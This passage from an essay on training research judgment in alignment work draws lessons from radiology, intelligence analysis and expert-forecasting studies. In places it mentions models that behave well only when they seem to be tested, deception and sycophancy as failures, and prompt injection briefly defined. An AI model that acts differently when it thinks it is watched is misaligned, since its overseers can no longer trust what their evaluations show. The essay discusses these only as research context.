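That result is fragile. It includes people who mentioned the gorilla only when asked follow-up questions. If only those who mentioned it during the task count as having noticed it, the difference is no longer statistically significant. The analysts were also about 20 years older on average, and age may increase inattentional blindness. Robson and Tangen respond that age should then have affected detection of the small gorilla too, but slightly more analysts than novices saw it.

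The table puts their results beside comparisons from Hults and colleagues.

| Unexpected thing | More experienced people who noticed | Less experienced people who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Gorilla in a lung CT scan | 17% of radiologists | 0% of people without medical training |
| Gorilla's head in a chest X-ray | 4% of anaesthesiologists | 7% of trainees |
| Huge gorilla in a fingerprint | 10% of analysts | 45% of novices |
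| Small gorilla in a fingerprint | 30% of analysts | 20% of novices |
| Patient moving their head during surgery | 42% of anaesthesiologists | 83% of medical students |
| Disconnected oxygen supply | 30% of resuscitation experts | 20% of people with basic or no training |
| Gun on a car's dashboard | 67% of experienced police officers | 42% of trainees |

Hults and colleagues call the role of expertise uncertain, mainly because most of the studies are small. Experience may help when the unexpected thing matters to the job, as a gun matters to a police officer, and hurt when it resembles something experts have learned to ignore. The head movement fits this only loosely. The anaesthesiologists were watching for heart and breathing problems, and the students may have had less idea what was normal. The breast mass is a reason not to rely on this pattern, since it mattered a great deal and experience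 didn't help.

Alignment researchers often can't tell yet whether an unexpected result is irrelevant, like the gorilla, or important, like the breast mass. A researcher who has read thousands of model outputs will have learned to skip odd phrasing and formatting glitches. This usually saves time, but a new kind of misbehaviour might at first look like a glitch.

Picking more attentive people probably won't solve this. A meta-analysis of 74 samples found that standard tests of attention and memory barely predict who notices unexpected objects. Hults and colleagues suggest an additional review by someone with a different task or different expectations, who may be expecting the object. An alignment team could have a colleague who is studying something else also read the transcripts from an experiment on honesty.

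### When one finding hides another

*Satisfaction of search* means that finding one abnormality makes a radiologist more likely to miss a second. Brady reports that a classification of 1,269 errors at a US Army medical centre put 22% in this category. The effect resembles the Einstellung effect in chess, where a player's first idea hides a better solution to the same problem, but in radiology both findings are real.

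The name "satisfaction of search" comes from the original explanation, that radiologists feel satisfied after the first finding and stop looking. Later experiments counted against that explanation. Researchers use eye tracking to separate misses into three kinds: *search errors*, in which the eyes never reach the target; *recognition errors*, in which they rest on it briefly and move on; and *decision errors*, in which the person looks at it for a long time or repeatedly and still doesn't report it. Wu and Wolfe describe a study of chest X-rays in which 58% of satisfaction-of-search misses were decision errors, 35% were recognition errors, and very few were search errors. In some abdominal examinations, however, search errors were the main problem.

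Telling a radiologist to keep looking won't help much if their eyes have already reached the second abnormality. The same may apply to a researcher who finds a bug that explains half of a surprising result, because she may see a second problem in the data and attribute it to the bug. It would probably help her more to ask what the result should look like if the bug were the only problem, and to compare that with the actual result.

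People also don't know very well where they have looked. In an experiment by Melissa Võ and colleagues, people viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on 12 places where they thought their eyes had rested. They were no more accurate than when they guessed where somebody else would have looked. Researchers who keep a list of what they have checked should therefore write it as they check rather than from memory.

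### What training changes

Dutch radiology residents, doctors training to be radiologists, take the same national test twice a year. Waite and colleagues report that their score for interpreting images rises by 16.8 percentage points in the first year, and that the yearly gain then halves each year to about 2 points at the end of training. The estimated ceiling is 56% of the maximum score (the test subtracts wrong answers from right ones). Experience after training doesn't guarantee skill. In one study of lung nodules, a first-year resident did better than a chest specialist.

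Van Montfort and colleagues used five years of these tests, taken by 648 residents, to check whether the way residents scroll through CT scans changes with training as the theories predict. With each year of training, the share of time spent on long runs through most of the scan fell by 0.9 percentage points from about 20%, which fits a faster global impression. The share spent on slices relevant to the question rose by 1.7 percentage points, which fits information reduction. The odds of a correct diagnosis rose by about 40% a year, but neither scrolling measure predicted who got the diagnosis right.

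This is evidence against teaching judgment by having students copy what experts visibly do. In another study, radiographers with over ten years' experience had eye movements much like those of senior radiologists. Residents' eye movements were less similar, but they made better diagnoses than the radiographers. A junior researcher could likewise copy the order in which a senior colleague opens plots and still not see what the colleague sees in them.

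In *perceptual training*, learners judge many cases and get the right answer immediately after each one, with little or no explanation of the rules. In Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues' *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs* (2017), novices looked for broken hips in X-rays. After 1,280 images and 52 minutes of training, the best novices were about 90% accurate, comparable to board-certified radiologists. That comparison isn't quite fair, because it sets the best novices against ordinary specialists. The task was also easy enough that novices beat chance before any training.

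Sha, Toh and colleagues (2020), in *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs*, gave 60 novices a harder task, on which they started at chance level. On each trial, a novice saw two X-rays side by side, chose the one with a tumour and clicked on the tumour's suspected location. The computer corrected them after each step. They did 180 trials a day for four days. They improved on images they had never seen, though they remained far from perfect. Thirty pairs of images shown six times a day worked about as well as 60 pairs shown three times. The novices did poorly on new images when they saw only the tumour, cut out of its surroundings, and much better when the cutout included some of the tissue around it. They had apparently learned how a tumour differs from the surrounding tissue. Every group received training, so the study can't separate the effect of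 the corrections from the effect of doing the task for four days.

Waite and colleagues describe computer modules of this kind that taught medical students to diagnose skin and tissue samples and trainee anaesthesiologists to read heart ultrasounds. Learners were still faster and more accurate six months later, and their gains were larger than traditional teaching usually achieves. But all these gains are near transfer, meaning that they apply to new cases of the type that people practised. Radiologists' skill does not extend to every visual search, since they are no better than other people at finding Waldo in the *Where's Waldo?* picture books.

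Teaching people an explicit procedure has had mixed results. In *systematic viewing*, students follow a mental checklist, inspecting each part of the anatomy in a fixed order. In one study that Waite and colleagues review, students who learned it covered more of the image but interpreted it no better than students who hadn't, and a second study had similar results. Experts don't follow such an order. Narrower instructions worked better. Physician assistants who learned a specific search pattern for chest X-rays found more nodules. Residents improved more when they learned to keep their eyes on one part of the lung while scrolling through the slices than when they learned to search each slice widely.

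None of these procedures is a written mental model, though. A viewing order lists where students should look, but it contains no beliefs about disease that a critic could correct.

### What a set of practice cases needs

The chest X-rays in the lung cancer study came from a Japanese database in which laboratory tests of tissue or cells had confirmed the cancers. Radiologists seldom get such reliable confirmation in daily work, where an error usually means a large departure from what their peers would say, and peer opinion is an unreliable standard. Brady describes three experienced radiologists who reread 60 abdominal and pelvic CT scans without knowing who had first reported them. They had major disagreements with 26% of their colleagues' reports and 32% of their own.

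Knowing the outcome also distorts judgments about what was visible beforehand. When radiologists reviewed earlier mammograms of women who were later diagnosed with breast cancer, they found signs of cancer in 41% of cases if they didn't know about the later findings and in 75% if they did. A mentor who builds exercises from finished projects has the same problem, because a clue that seems obvious now may have been almost invisible at the time. The answer to each exercise therefore needs to rest on more than the mentor's opinion, such as a result that other teams have reproduced. It also helps to have a colleague who doesn't know the outcome try the exercise first.

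The set should also contain things the learner wasn't asked to find. If every exercise asks whether a model's code is secure, learners will get better at judging code but may learn to ignore everything else. A trainer could put a hostile remark about humans into a few of the transcripts and see who mentions it. Such remarks work best if they are rare and vary in form, because people who have found one planted surprise start looking for the next. Chen and colleagues recommend showing cases about as often as they occur in practice, but note that even a few examples of a rare disease will overrepresent it.

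Most transcripts should therefore contain no surprise. Radiologists who expect more abnormalities look longer and become less confident that normal images are normal. A researcher who learns to see anomalies everywhere will waste months. Scoring false alarms along with misses, as $d'$ does, lets the trainer tell whether learners have become better at noticing surprises or just more suspicious.

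## How a wrong model survives contrary evidence: intelligence analysis

Intelligence analysts, who tell governments what other countries are doing and may do next, work from fragments of evidence, some of which an opponent may have planted. A radiologist can often check a reading against a biopsy, but analysts learn years later whether they were right, or never learn. Alignment researchers are in a similar position. They understand only part of what happens inside a model, a model may behave well because it is being tested, and some of the systems they worry about don't exist yet.

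An analyst may learn little even from a clear outcome. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Richards Heuer (1999) points out that when a predicted event happens, the analyst usually can't be sure it happened for the predicted reasons. The book collects articles he wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. He chose the psychology experiments that seemed most relevant to their work, so the book isn't a systematic review.

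### Heuer's account of mind-sets

Heuer uses *mind-set* to mean the expectations through which a person takes in new information. He treats it as nearly equivalent to a mental model, except that people have usually worked out a mental model more fully and put more of it into words. He thinks mind-sets are unavoidable, because nobody could cope with the volume of incoming information without some idea of what to expect, and that analysts who believe they have no preconceptions are deluding themselves. His remedy is to state assumptions and reasoning as explicitly as possible so that other people can challenge them. This is very close to the proposal for training research taste, but Heuer argues for his remedy without testing it.

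He also thinks people see what they expect to see, and doubts they have much tendency to see what they want to see. If he is right, a researcher with no emotional stake in a hypothesis can still keep believing it despite contrary evidence.

Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed playing cards to people. Some cards had the wrong color, such as red spades and black hearts, and people identified these more slowly and less accurately than normal cards. They improved once they knew about the miscolored cards, but never identified them as well as normal ones.

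Gradual change is especially easy to miss. Heuer illustrates this with a series of drawings, devised by Gerald Fisher in 1967, in which a man turns into a woman in tiny steps. People shown only a certain middle drawing are equally likely to see a man or a woman. People who view the series in order, from either end, keep seeing the figure they started with long after that drawing.

The experiment closest to an analyst's work is Bruner and Mary Potter's, published in *Science* in 1964. They projected out-of-focus pictures of ordinary things, such as a dog on grass or a fire hydrant, and slowly sharpened them. The blurrier the picture was at the start, the clearer it had to become before people recognised it. Looking at the blur for longer had the same effect. Heuer's explanation is that people make an early guess, grow more confident in it, and fit each slightly clearer picture to it, so overturning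 the guess takes much more information than forming it did.

If this applies to intelligence work, an analyst who has followed a problem since the first vague reports is worse placed to judge it than someone who comes to it later. Heuer keeps the claim conditional, since recognising a hydrant is not much like judging a government's intentions, and analysts can reread their files. Still, a research team could easily take the precaution of keeping one colleague away from its preliminary plots and showing that person only the finished data.

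A wrong model can also survive because the evidence against it arrives a little at a time. Heuer quotes the US intelligence agencies' review of their own performance before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, which found that analysts had often compared each day's reports only with those of the day before. Suppose an analyst puts the odds of war at 1 to 20, and each day brings a report that is 1.5 times as likely if war is coming as if it isn't. One report moves the odds only to 1.5 to 20, which is easy to dismiss. Ten independent reports multiply the odds by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, and make war nearly three times as likely as peace. Real reports are seldom independent, so the true shift would be smaller, but an analyst who returns to 1 to 20 every morning would miss it.

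### When more information adds only confidence

*Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy* (Paul Slovic, 1973) describes an experiment with eight expert handicappers, people who predict the results of horse races. From a list of 88 facts about each horse, such as the weight it would carry, each expert picked the 5, 10, 20 and 40 he would most like to know. The experts then predicted the top five finishers in 40 real but disguised races, once with each amount of information.

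On average, Slovic's eight handicappers were as accurate with 5 facts as with 40. With more information, three got worse, two got better and three stayed the same, but all eight became more confident. Their confidence roughly matched their accuracy with 5 facts and exceeded their accuracy when they had more. Slovic also found that when they judged the same race twice, their rankings changed more between attempts if they had more facts.

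The study had only eight experts, and its design made the later facts look less useful because each expert had already chosen his best five. But that doesn't explain why their confidence kept rising. Heuer describes a similar result from Stuart Oskamp's 1965 study of 32 clinical psychologists. They read a case file in four parts and, after each part, answered the same 25 questions about the person. Their confidence rose strongly, but their accuracy hardly improved. In a later forecasting tournament, however, confidence and accuracy rose together as news came in.

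Heuer concludes that more detail about a factor the analyst has already considered mostly adds confidence, but that accuracy improves when the analyst learns that an important factor has changed or that a different factor matters more. An alignment researcher who has seen a model refuse dangerous requests would mostly gain detail from reading a hundred more refusals. Learning that the model refuses only when a request looks like a test would change what the researcher thinks the refusals mean.

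Another of his examples suggests that people can describe their own mental models inaccurately. Stock market analysts predicted the long-term price rise of 50 shares from figures such as price-earnings ratios. They then explained how they had weighed each figure, in enough detail for another person to copy the method. The experimenters fitted a statistical model to the analysts' actual predictions. In at least eight such experiments, including this one, the fitted model described people's decisions better than their own explanations did. People believed they had weighed many factors but had mostly relied on a few. A researcher's written reasons for choosing a project may be just as sincere and inaccurate, so somebody should compare them with the researcher's actual choices.

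Stating hypotheses still seems to help people search. Medical students who said they collected information thoroughly made worse diagnoses than average, and Heuer thinks explicit hypotheses make the search more efficient. He also concludes from the blurred pictures that analysts should suspend judgment for as long as possible. The two pieces of advice seem to conflict, but an analyst can follow both by writing down several hypotheses early without adopting one.

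### Israel in 1973

On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. *Perception, Misperception and Surprise in the Yom Kippur War* (Ben-Zvi, 1995) reconstructs the Israeli leaders' reasoning, using the declassified report of the Agranat Commission, the official inquiry. Most of the leaders had assumed that the Arab states would not start a war until they could control the skies, and did not expect a full-scale attack before 1975. In the two weeks before the war, they received plenty of evidence against this view.

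| Date in 1973 | What the Israelis learned | What they made of it |
|---|---|---|
| 24–26 September | Syrian tanks were massing near the Golan Heights, and 31 anti-aircraft missile batteries covered the area, up from one in January | Defence minister Moshe Dayan expected a limited Syrian attack and sent reinforcements |
| 25 September | King Hussein of Jordan warned them of an attack on both fronts | Dayan grew more worried, mainly about Syria |
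| 29 September | Egypt was practising with whole divisions and had stockpiled more ammunition than ever reported before | Military intelligence called it an exercise |
| 1 October | Egyptian engineers were clearing minefields and bringing pontoon bridges to the Suez Canal | Dayan still accepted that it was an exercise |
| 4 October | Soviet aircraft were arriving to evacuate advisers' families, and photographs showed an unprecedented Egyptian build-up | Most leaders came to expect war on both fronts |

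The belief that Egypt was only holding an exercise came from Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence. It was a good explanation in the way the smothered mate was a good chess move. Egypt had announced no war, armies do hold exercises near borders, and an exercise could account for most of what the Israelis saw. But intercepted radio traffic, for example, revealed better field communications than a routine exercise needed. By 26 September, Dayan had given up the assumption about air power for Syria because he could think of no harmless reason for Syria to place its missiles at the front instead of around Damascus. He kept the assumption for Egypt for another eight days because no single clue there was as hard to explain away.

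By the morning of 6 October, Israel's leaders were almost certain that war would start that day, and they still did too little. The chief of staff, David Elazar, wanted to strike Syria first and mobilise all combat reserves. Dayan opposed him, and Prime Minister Golda Meir ruled out the strike. She authorised a large-scale mobilisation less than five hours before the attack. Dayan feared that Israel would lose international support if it fired first, and he was confident that the regular army and air force could hold both fronts in the meantime.

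That confidence depended on old evidence. In 1971 and 1972, Egypt's own generals thought that even a limited attack without adequate air defences could end in disaster, and the Israelis knew it. In 1973 the Soviet Union sent Egypt large amounts of new equipment, and the generals now planned for their troops to cross the canal and stay within range of their own anti-aircraft missiles, so Egypt no longer needed to control the skies. Israeli intelligence reported the new missiles in full, but the general staff did not change its view of what Egypt could do.

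Ben-Zvi thinks the Israelis revised their view of Arab intentions because the troop movements broke sharply with an established pattern. Arab military strength had grown slowly, so the Israelis could fit each new report into the old picture, much as people do with Fisher's drawings. The same thing could happen to a company that considers a model safe because it is too weak to carry out an attack. The model may have been too weak when someone tested it, and then become capable through small improvements that nobody thought worth a new test.

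### Five failures out of five

Ben-Zvi's earlier study, *Hindsight and Foresight* (1976), compares this war with the German invasion of the Soviet Union, Pearl Harbor, China's entry into the Korean War and China's 1962 war with India. It distinguishes strategic assumptions, which are beliefs about when another state would attack, from evidence of what that state is doing, which Heuer calls tactical indicators. Whenever the two conflicted, the strategic assumption prevailed and nobody reassessed it.

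Heuer gives another example in his chapter *Keeping an Open Mind*, India's nuclear test of 1998. American analysts assumed that fear of US sanctions would stop the new Indian government from testing. Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the failure, blamed an "everybody-thinks-like-us mind-set". An alignment researcher who predicts what a model will do by imagining herself in its place makes the same kind of assumption, and the model is much less like her than the Indian government was like the American one. More recently, Israel's prevailing conception of Hamas played a significant role in the failure of October 7, 2023, according to *Strategic Surprise*, from the Israeli research institute INSS.

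Heuer follows Ben-Zvi in recommending that analysts give tactical indicators more weight, but five failures can't establish that they should. A study of surprise attacks will almost always find that somebody discounted the warning signs. It leaves out the occasions when analysts trusted an assumption over an alarming report and were right, such as when earlier Egyptian exercises were only exercises. Without those cases, nobody can work out how many false alarms the extra weight would cause. Historians also know which reports turned out to matter, so hindsight can mislead them as it misled the radiologists who reviewed old mammograms.

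Ben-Zvi's later work complicates the result. According to the 1995 article, most Israeli leaders did abandon the assumption that there would be no war, in Syria's case at least ten days before it began, but they failed to revise their estimate of Arab strength.

### What happens when someone keeps score

One way around this problem is to score an office's ordinary forecasts, including the successes. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored forecasts by 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa. Between March 2005 and December 2011, the analysts' internal reports gave numerical probabilities for many of their forecasts. Experts from outside the division checked the outcomes, which were clear for 1,514 forecasts.

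In 94% of cases, the analysts were on the right side of 50%. Mandel and Barnes also calculated a *Brier score*, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $f_i$ is the stated probability, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The analysts scored 0.074.

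The score has three parts, $B = V - D + C$. $V$, here 0.240, is the score a person would get by always forecasting the overall frequency of the events. $D$, or discrimination, measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't, and it was 0.182. $C$, the calibration error, was 0.016, which means the probabilities were typically off by about 13 percentage points. Discrimination was 76% of its maximum, compared with about 20% for the best political experts in an earlier study by Philip Tetlock.

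Most of the calibration error came from underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes made the analysts' forecasts more accurate by changing 75% to 90% and 90% to certainty, with similar changes at the low end. This cut the typical error to under 5 points, though they chose the correction using the same forecasts they tested it on. The analysts were more underconfident on difficult and important questions. Mandel and Barnes suspect that analysts become cautious because they must defend their forecasts to sceptical managers and policymakers.

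These analysts don't seem to cling to wrong ideas. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, scored 2,013 forecasts and again found the analysts well calibrated but somewhat underconfident. It found no sign that they did well just because their topics were easy. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* cites experiments in which British analysts showed little confirmation bias.

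An analyst can get a good average score and still fail to warn of a disaster. If she puts the chance of war at 5% every week for 100 weeks and war breaks out in one of them, her Brier score is 0.0115. That is far better than the Canadians' score, although she gave no more warning in that week than in any other. However, her discrimination would be zero, while the Canadians' was high and did not differ significantly between more and less important questions, so they were not just betting that nothing would happen.

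The judgments the study left out matter more for research taste. Mandel and Barnes did not score the quarter of the 3,881 judgments in the Canadian reports that explained why something had happened. "This is an exercise" and "the low self-rating is a glitch" are both judgments of that kind. They also left out forecasts too vague to score, though treating those as 50% guesses raised the Brier score only to 0.097.

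Other officials have done much worse. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials estimated the chances that statements were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they considered 90% likely were true 57% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, so they would have done better by answering 50% to everything.

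Friedman measured quick intuitions. The Canadians wrote about regions they knew well, and managers and often colleagues reviewed their drafts. The review may explain some of the difference, but the people and questions also differed. Friedman also describes two smaller studies of American analysts. One found overconfident early judgments about nuclear proliferation that improved over time, and the other found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others.

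A mentor therefore can't assume that a researcher is overconfident. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* objects that analysts' training warns about overconfidence but almost ignores underconfidence, and so could make cautious people even vaguer. It makes more sense to score some of the researcher's predictions before deciding what to correct.

### Warning signs in a research team

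The simplest check is to ask a team what result would change its mind about its central assumption. Heuer thinks an analyst who can't name one may be too entrenched to notice conflicting evidence. Naming an experiment that nobody could run is also a weak answer.

He also recommends keeping a record of surprises, because a single surprise is easy to dismiss but several together may point to another explanation. For example, a team might believe that fine-tuning on insecure code affects only how a model writes code. It might then blame the low self-rating on the wording of the question, a hostile answer on random sampling, and some bad medical advice on the original training data. Each explanation is plausible, but the team has needed three separate ones to keep its belief.

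The Israeli case suggests asking how old the supporting evidence is. If a team last tested its main assumption on a model from two generations ago, its confidence may be out of date, however good the original experiment was. The handicappers' example suggests also asking whether the team has become more confident because it tested the assumption or because it collected more examples of what it already knew.

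Nobody has shown that these signs identify teams with wrong models. A team with a correct model will also dismiss many odd results, because most odd results are glitches. A team can treat each dismissal as a prediction. If the wording of the question caused the low self-rating, the rating should rise when someone rewords the question, which takes a few minutes to check.

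## Choosing which research judgments can be trained

A researcher can test a reworded question on a model in a few minutes, but may wait years to learn whether an agenda was worth pursuing. Anyone training research taste should therefore first identify which judgments practice can improve.

### When an intuition deserves trust

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) gives two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must contain cues that reliably indicate what happens next, and the expert must have had a good chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed on these conditions when they wrote the paper together, although they had expected to disagree. Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which people's intuitions were wrong, while Klein had studied fire commanders,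 whose intuitions were often right.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some can tell that a baby has a dangerous infection before the blood test comes back positive. Stock pickers have no regular cues to learn, because any public sign that a share will rise should already have raised its price. People can still develop skill when chance affects the outcome. Good poker players lose many hands, but they can learn to recognise good bets because these pay off more often than bad ones.

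Quick feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands, so he infected them and his hunches came true. A mentor who expects a project to fail, and so gives it less time and computing power, can likewise cause it to fail.

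Both conditions apply to particular judgments, and one person can meet them for some parts of a job but not others. For example, auditors can be good at checking what customers owe a company and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein think this unevenness is normal. A 1992 review they cite lists intelligence analysts among the professions in which experienced people perform poorly, yet the Canadian analysts who forecast events in the Middle East and Africa did very well.

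The table applies the two conditions to some common decisions in alignment research. The entries are rough estimates.

| Decision | How regular are the cues? | When does the researcher find out? |
|---|---|---|
| Why did this training run fail? | Fairly regular, since the same bugs recur | Minutes to hours, when a fix works or doesn't |
| Is the difference between two runs more than noise? | Regular | Hours to days, by repeating the runs |
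| Will this method beat the existing one? | Weak, and they shift as models change | Days to weeks |
| Is this odd output a glitch or a new behaviour? | Mixed, since a new behaviour may resemble nothing seen before | Minutes for a first check, months for a full answer |
| Does this honesty test predict how a deployed model will behave? | Mostly unknown | Months or years, if ever |
| Which agenda will matter for future systems? | Probably weak | Years, if ever |

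A researcher may get hundreds of chances a year to learn why training runs fail, but only a few in a career to learn which research agendas succeed. Someone who is usually right about training runs may feel just as confident in their judgments about agendas. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor sign of accuracy, because it often depends on how well the available information fits together, even when that information is weak.

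### Using experimental results as the answer

To give feedback, a trainer needs a standard for deciding which judgments were right. Four candidates are experimental results, expert opinion, citations and later usefulness, of which experimental results depend least on personal taste.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested how well experts can predict such results. They described pairs of competing methods from published papers, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model (getting it to comply with requests it should refuse), without giving the results. Twenty-five researchers who work on language models and related systems predicted which method had done better on more of the paper's benchmarks, for pairs in areas they knew. Five of them judged each of the 45 pairs, taking about nine minutes per judgment.

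The majority vote was right for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about as often as a coin flip would be. The best expert in each area, picked with hindsight, was right only 60% of the time. Individual experts matched the majority vote 75.1% of the time, but this is weak evidence of shared taste. Each person's vote counts towards the majority, so five people flipping coins would match their own majority about 69% of the time.

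With so few pairs, the experts' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. The pairs were also harder than most, and both methods in each pair came from a published paper, so the study doesn't show whether experts can recognise a hopeless idea.

There do seem to be cues to learn. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. It then picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs and in 64.4% of the 45 that the experts had judged. Without fine-tuning, it did about as well as chance. This suggests that the experts struggled at least partly because they lacked practice, since few researchers see thousands of such comparisons with the answers. People might still learn less from the same pairs than the model did. Kahneman and Klein note that statistical methods tend to beat people when cues are weak, because the methods apply those cues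 consistently.

Wen and colleagues could not rule out that the model relies on superficial features. They did find that mathematical complexity misleads people, who often preferred the method with the more complex mathematics when it was worse. A researcher could find out whether she has this habit by judging a few dozen scored pairs of methods.

Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on answers alone raised its accuracy from 51.4% to 77%, but fine-tuning it on written reasoning that had led to right answers left it at 48%. Wen and colleagues suspect that the reasoning was often unsound, because the model wrote it when its accuracy was still close to chance. A person who writes down reasons for a judgment she hasn't learned to make may have the same problem.

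Trainers could build large sets of practice pairs in a similar way. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) built one from public leaderboards, which rank methods by benchmark score, but warns that the leaderboard records may contain errors.

Proposing a method that works is a different skill from picking the better of two methods. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), asked 28 safety researchers for training methods that would reduce a particular failure, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth), in a small model. The researchers averaged 2.5 years of technical AI safety work and had up to eight hours for each idea. Chen and colleagues implemented the researchers' 30 ideas, which covered seven kinds of failure. An idea scored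 zero if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities, or if it failed to improve the model on even one of the benchmarks for that failure. For three of the seven kinds of failure, every human idea scored zero.

A team of AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 beat the best human idea for all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. But the agents saw a score after every attempt, and their result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the researchers could not revise their ideas. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of who had better taste. It does suggest that experienced people's first guesses about training methods are often wrong, and that they could find this out with little compute, since each method needed only about half an hour of training on one GPU.

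Results on one benchmark can still mislead. When Chen and colleagues scored a team of agents on one benchmark for prompt injection (attacks that hide instructions in the text a model reads), the team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score. The same method closed 2% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third. A person who practises on one benchmark could likewise learn what works there and little else, so a set of exercises should draw on several.

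### How far experts agree

Many research decisions have no quick experiment to settle them, and the alternative is to ask experienced researchers. Their opinions make a good standard only if they agree with each other. Baig and colleagues measured this agreement in the TASTE study.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for empirical safety research, three for each of 45 questions. One question was how to anticipate attacks that existing tests don't cover. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and marked their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Four researchers judged each proposal alone, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Whenever a researcher preferred one proposal to another, Baig and colleagues checked whether the two people in the other pair had the same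 preference. Chance agreement is 50%.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgments | 53% | 49% |

Agreement across all judgments fell slightly after discussion, from 53% to 49%. Baig and colleagues emphasise a rise from 53% to 68%, but the 68% covers only strongly confident judgments, which already had 59% agreement before discussion. Six points of the 15-point gain therefore come from selecting the judgments people felt surest about. The other nine rest on about 60 or 70 comparisons at each stage, so they could be due to chance.

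Discussion may still have added something that averaging doesn't, since averaging the two partners' original scores gave only 57% agreement. Perhaps people who discovered they had misread a proposal became less confident, so the judgments they marked "strong" were now the ones other researchers shared. If so, discussion helped people learn which of their judgments to trust without improving those judgments. These figures measure agreement, not accuracy, so they don't contradict Kahneman and Klein's warning about confidence.

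For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart after discussion, and they limited how often any proposal could appear. On the 92 remaining pairs, other researchers agreed with the first researcher about 77% of the time. That figure describes the clearest cases, which Baig and colleagues selected partly because agreement on them was higher. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 answers and another supplied 27, so someone who trained on this set would mostly learn the preferences of two people.

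The researchers' recorded discussions contained 129 disagreements, which an AI model sorted by main cause:

- 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise.
- 21% came from giving different weight to importance, tractability and novelty.
- 17% came from one person misreading the proposal.
- 9% came from one person not knowing about earlier work.
- 6% came from confusing text.
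- 5% came from uncertainty about how far a proposal had to answer the question.
- 19% had other causes.

Slower reading and a literature search would remove many of the misreadings and gaps in knowledge, which make up about a quarter of the total. Experiments could settle some disagreements about facts, but not how much novelty is worth. A mentor can still explain how she weighs novelty and why.

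The researchers also worked quickly, spending about six minutes on each proposal in the first round. A commenter on Baig and colleagues' LessWrong post announcing the study doubted that this was long enough to form a considered opinion. With more time, the researchers might have agreed more, at least where misreading caused the disagreement.

AI models matched the benchmark's answers less often than other researchers did. Of the 19 models tested, Claude Fable 5 scored highest at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest at 41%. Only Fable 5 beat chance by more than the likely sampling error, and only narrowly. It scored 48% at its lowest reasoning effort, so thinking longer seemed to help. These results are from August 2026 and leave out the newest models, so a mentor who wants an AI model to mark exercises should first test it on pairs like these.

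It is also hard to tell whether a written exercise measures the writer's taste or an AI tool's. On the research-taste test MATS gave applicants, 24 who had apparently misused AI tools averaged 64 points, the same as the top-rated group.

### How opinions change once the work is done

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compares expert ratings of research ideas with expert ratings of the finished projects. Forty-three researchers each spent about 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. Reviewers did not know which ideas came from the AI system.

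| Average rating out of 10 | Idea only | Finished project |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Excitement, AI ideas | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Excitement, human ideas | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Reviewers could have misjudged individual human ideas even though the average ratings stayed steady, because increases and decreases cancel out in an average. Si and colleagues found that early and late ratings of the same idea were, in most cases, only weakly correlated. The AI ideas first rated most exciting tended to end up rated less exciting than the other AI ideas.

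Reviewers who saw only an idea often assumed the method would work, while reviewers of the finished project could see whether it had and also noticed missing comparisons and badly chosen measurements. One AI idea excited an early reviewer because it included a study with native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried it out replaced the native speakers with an AI judge, and a later reviewer complained about the lack of human evaluation. A learner can practise spotting this risk by writing down which part of a proposal makes it attractive, then estimating whether a limited budget will allow for that part.

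All the ideas in this study were about prompting language models, and the later ratings are still opinions, though better informed ones. But these ratings suggest that a mentor should treat experts' ratings of ideas that haven't been carried out as a weak standard, even when the experts agree.

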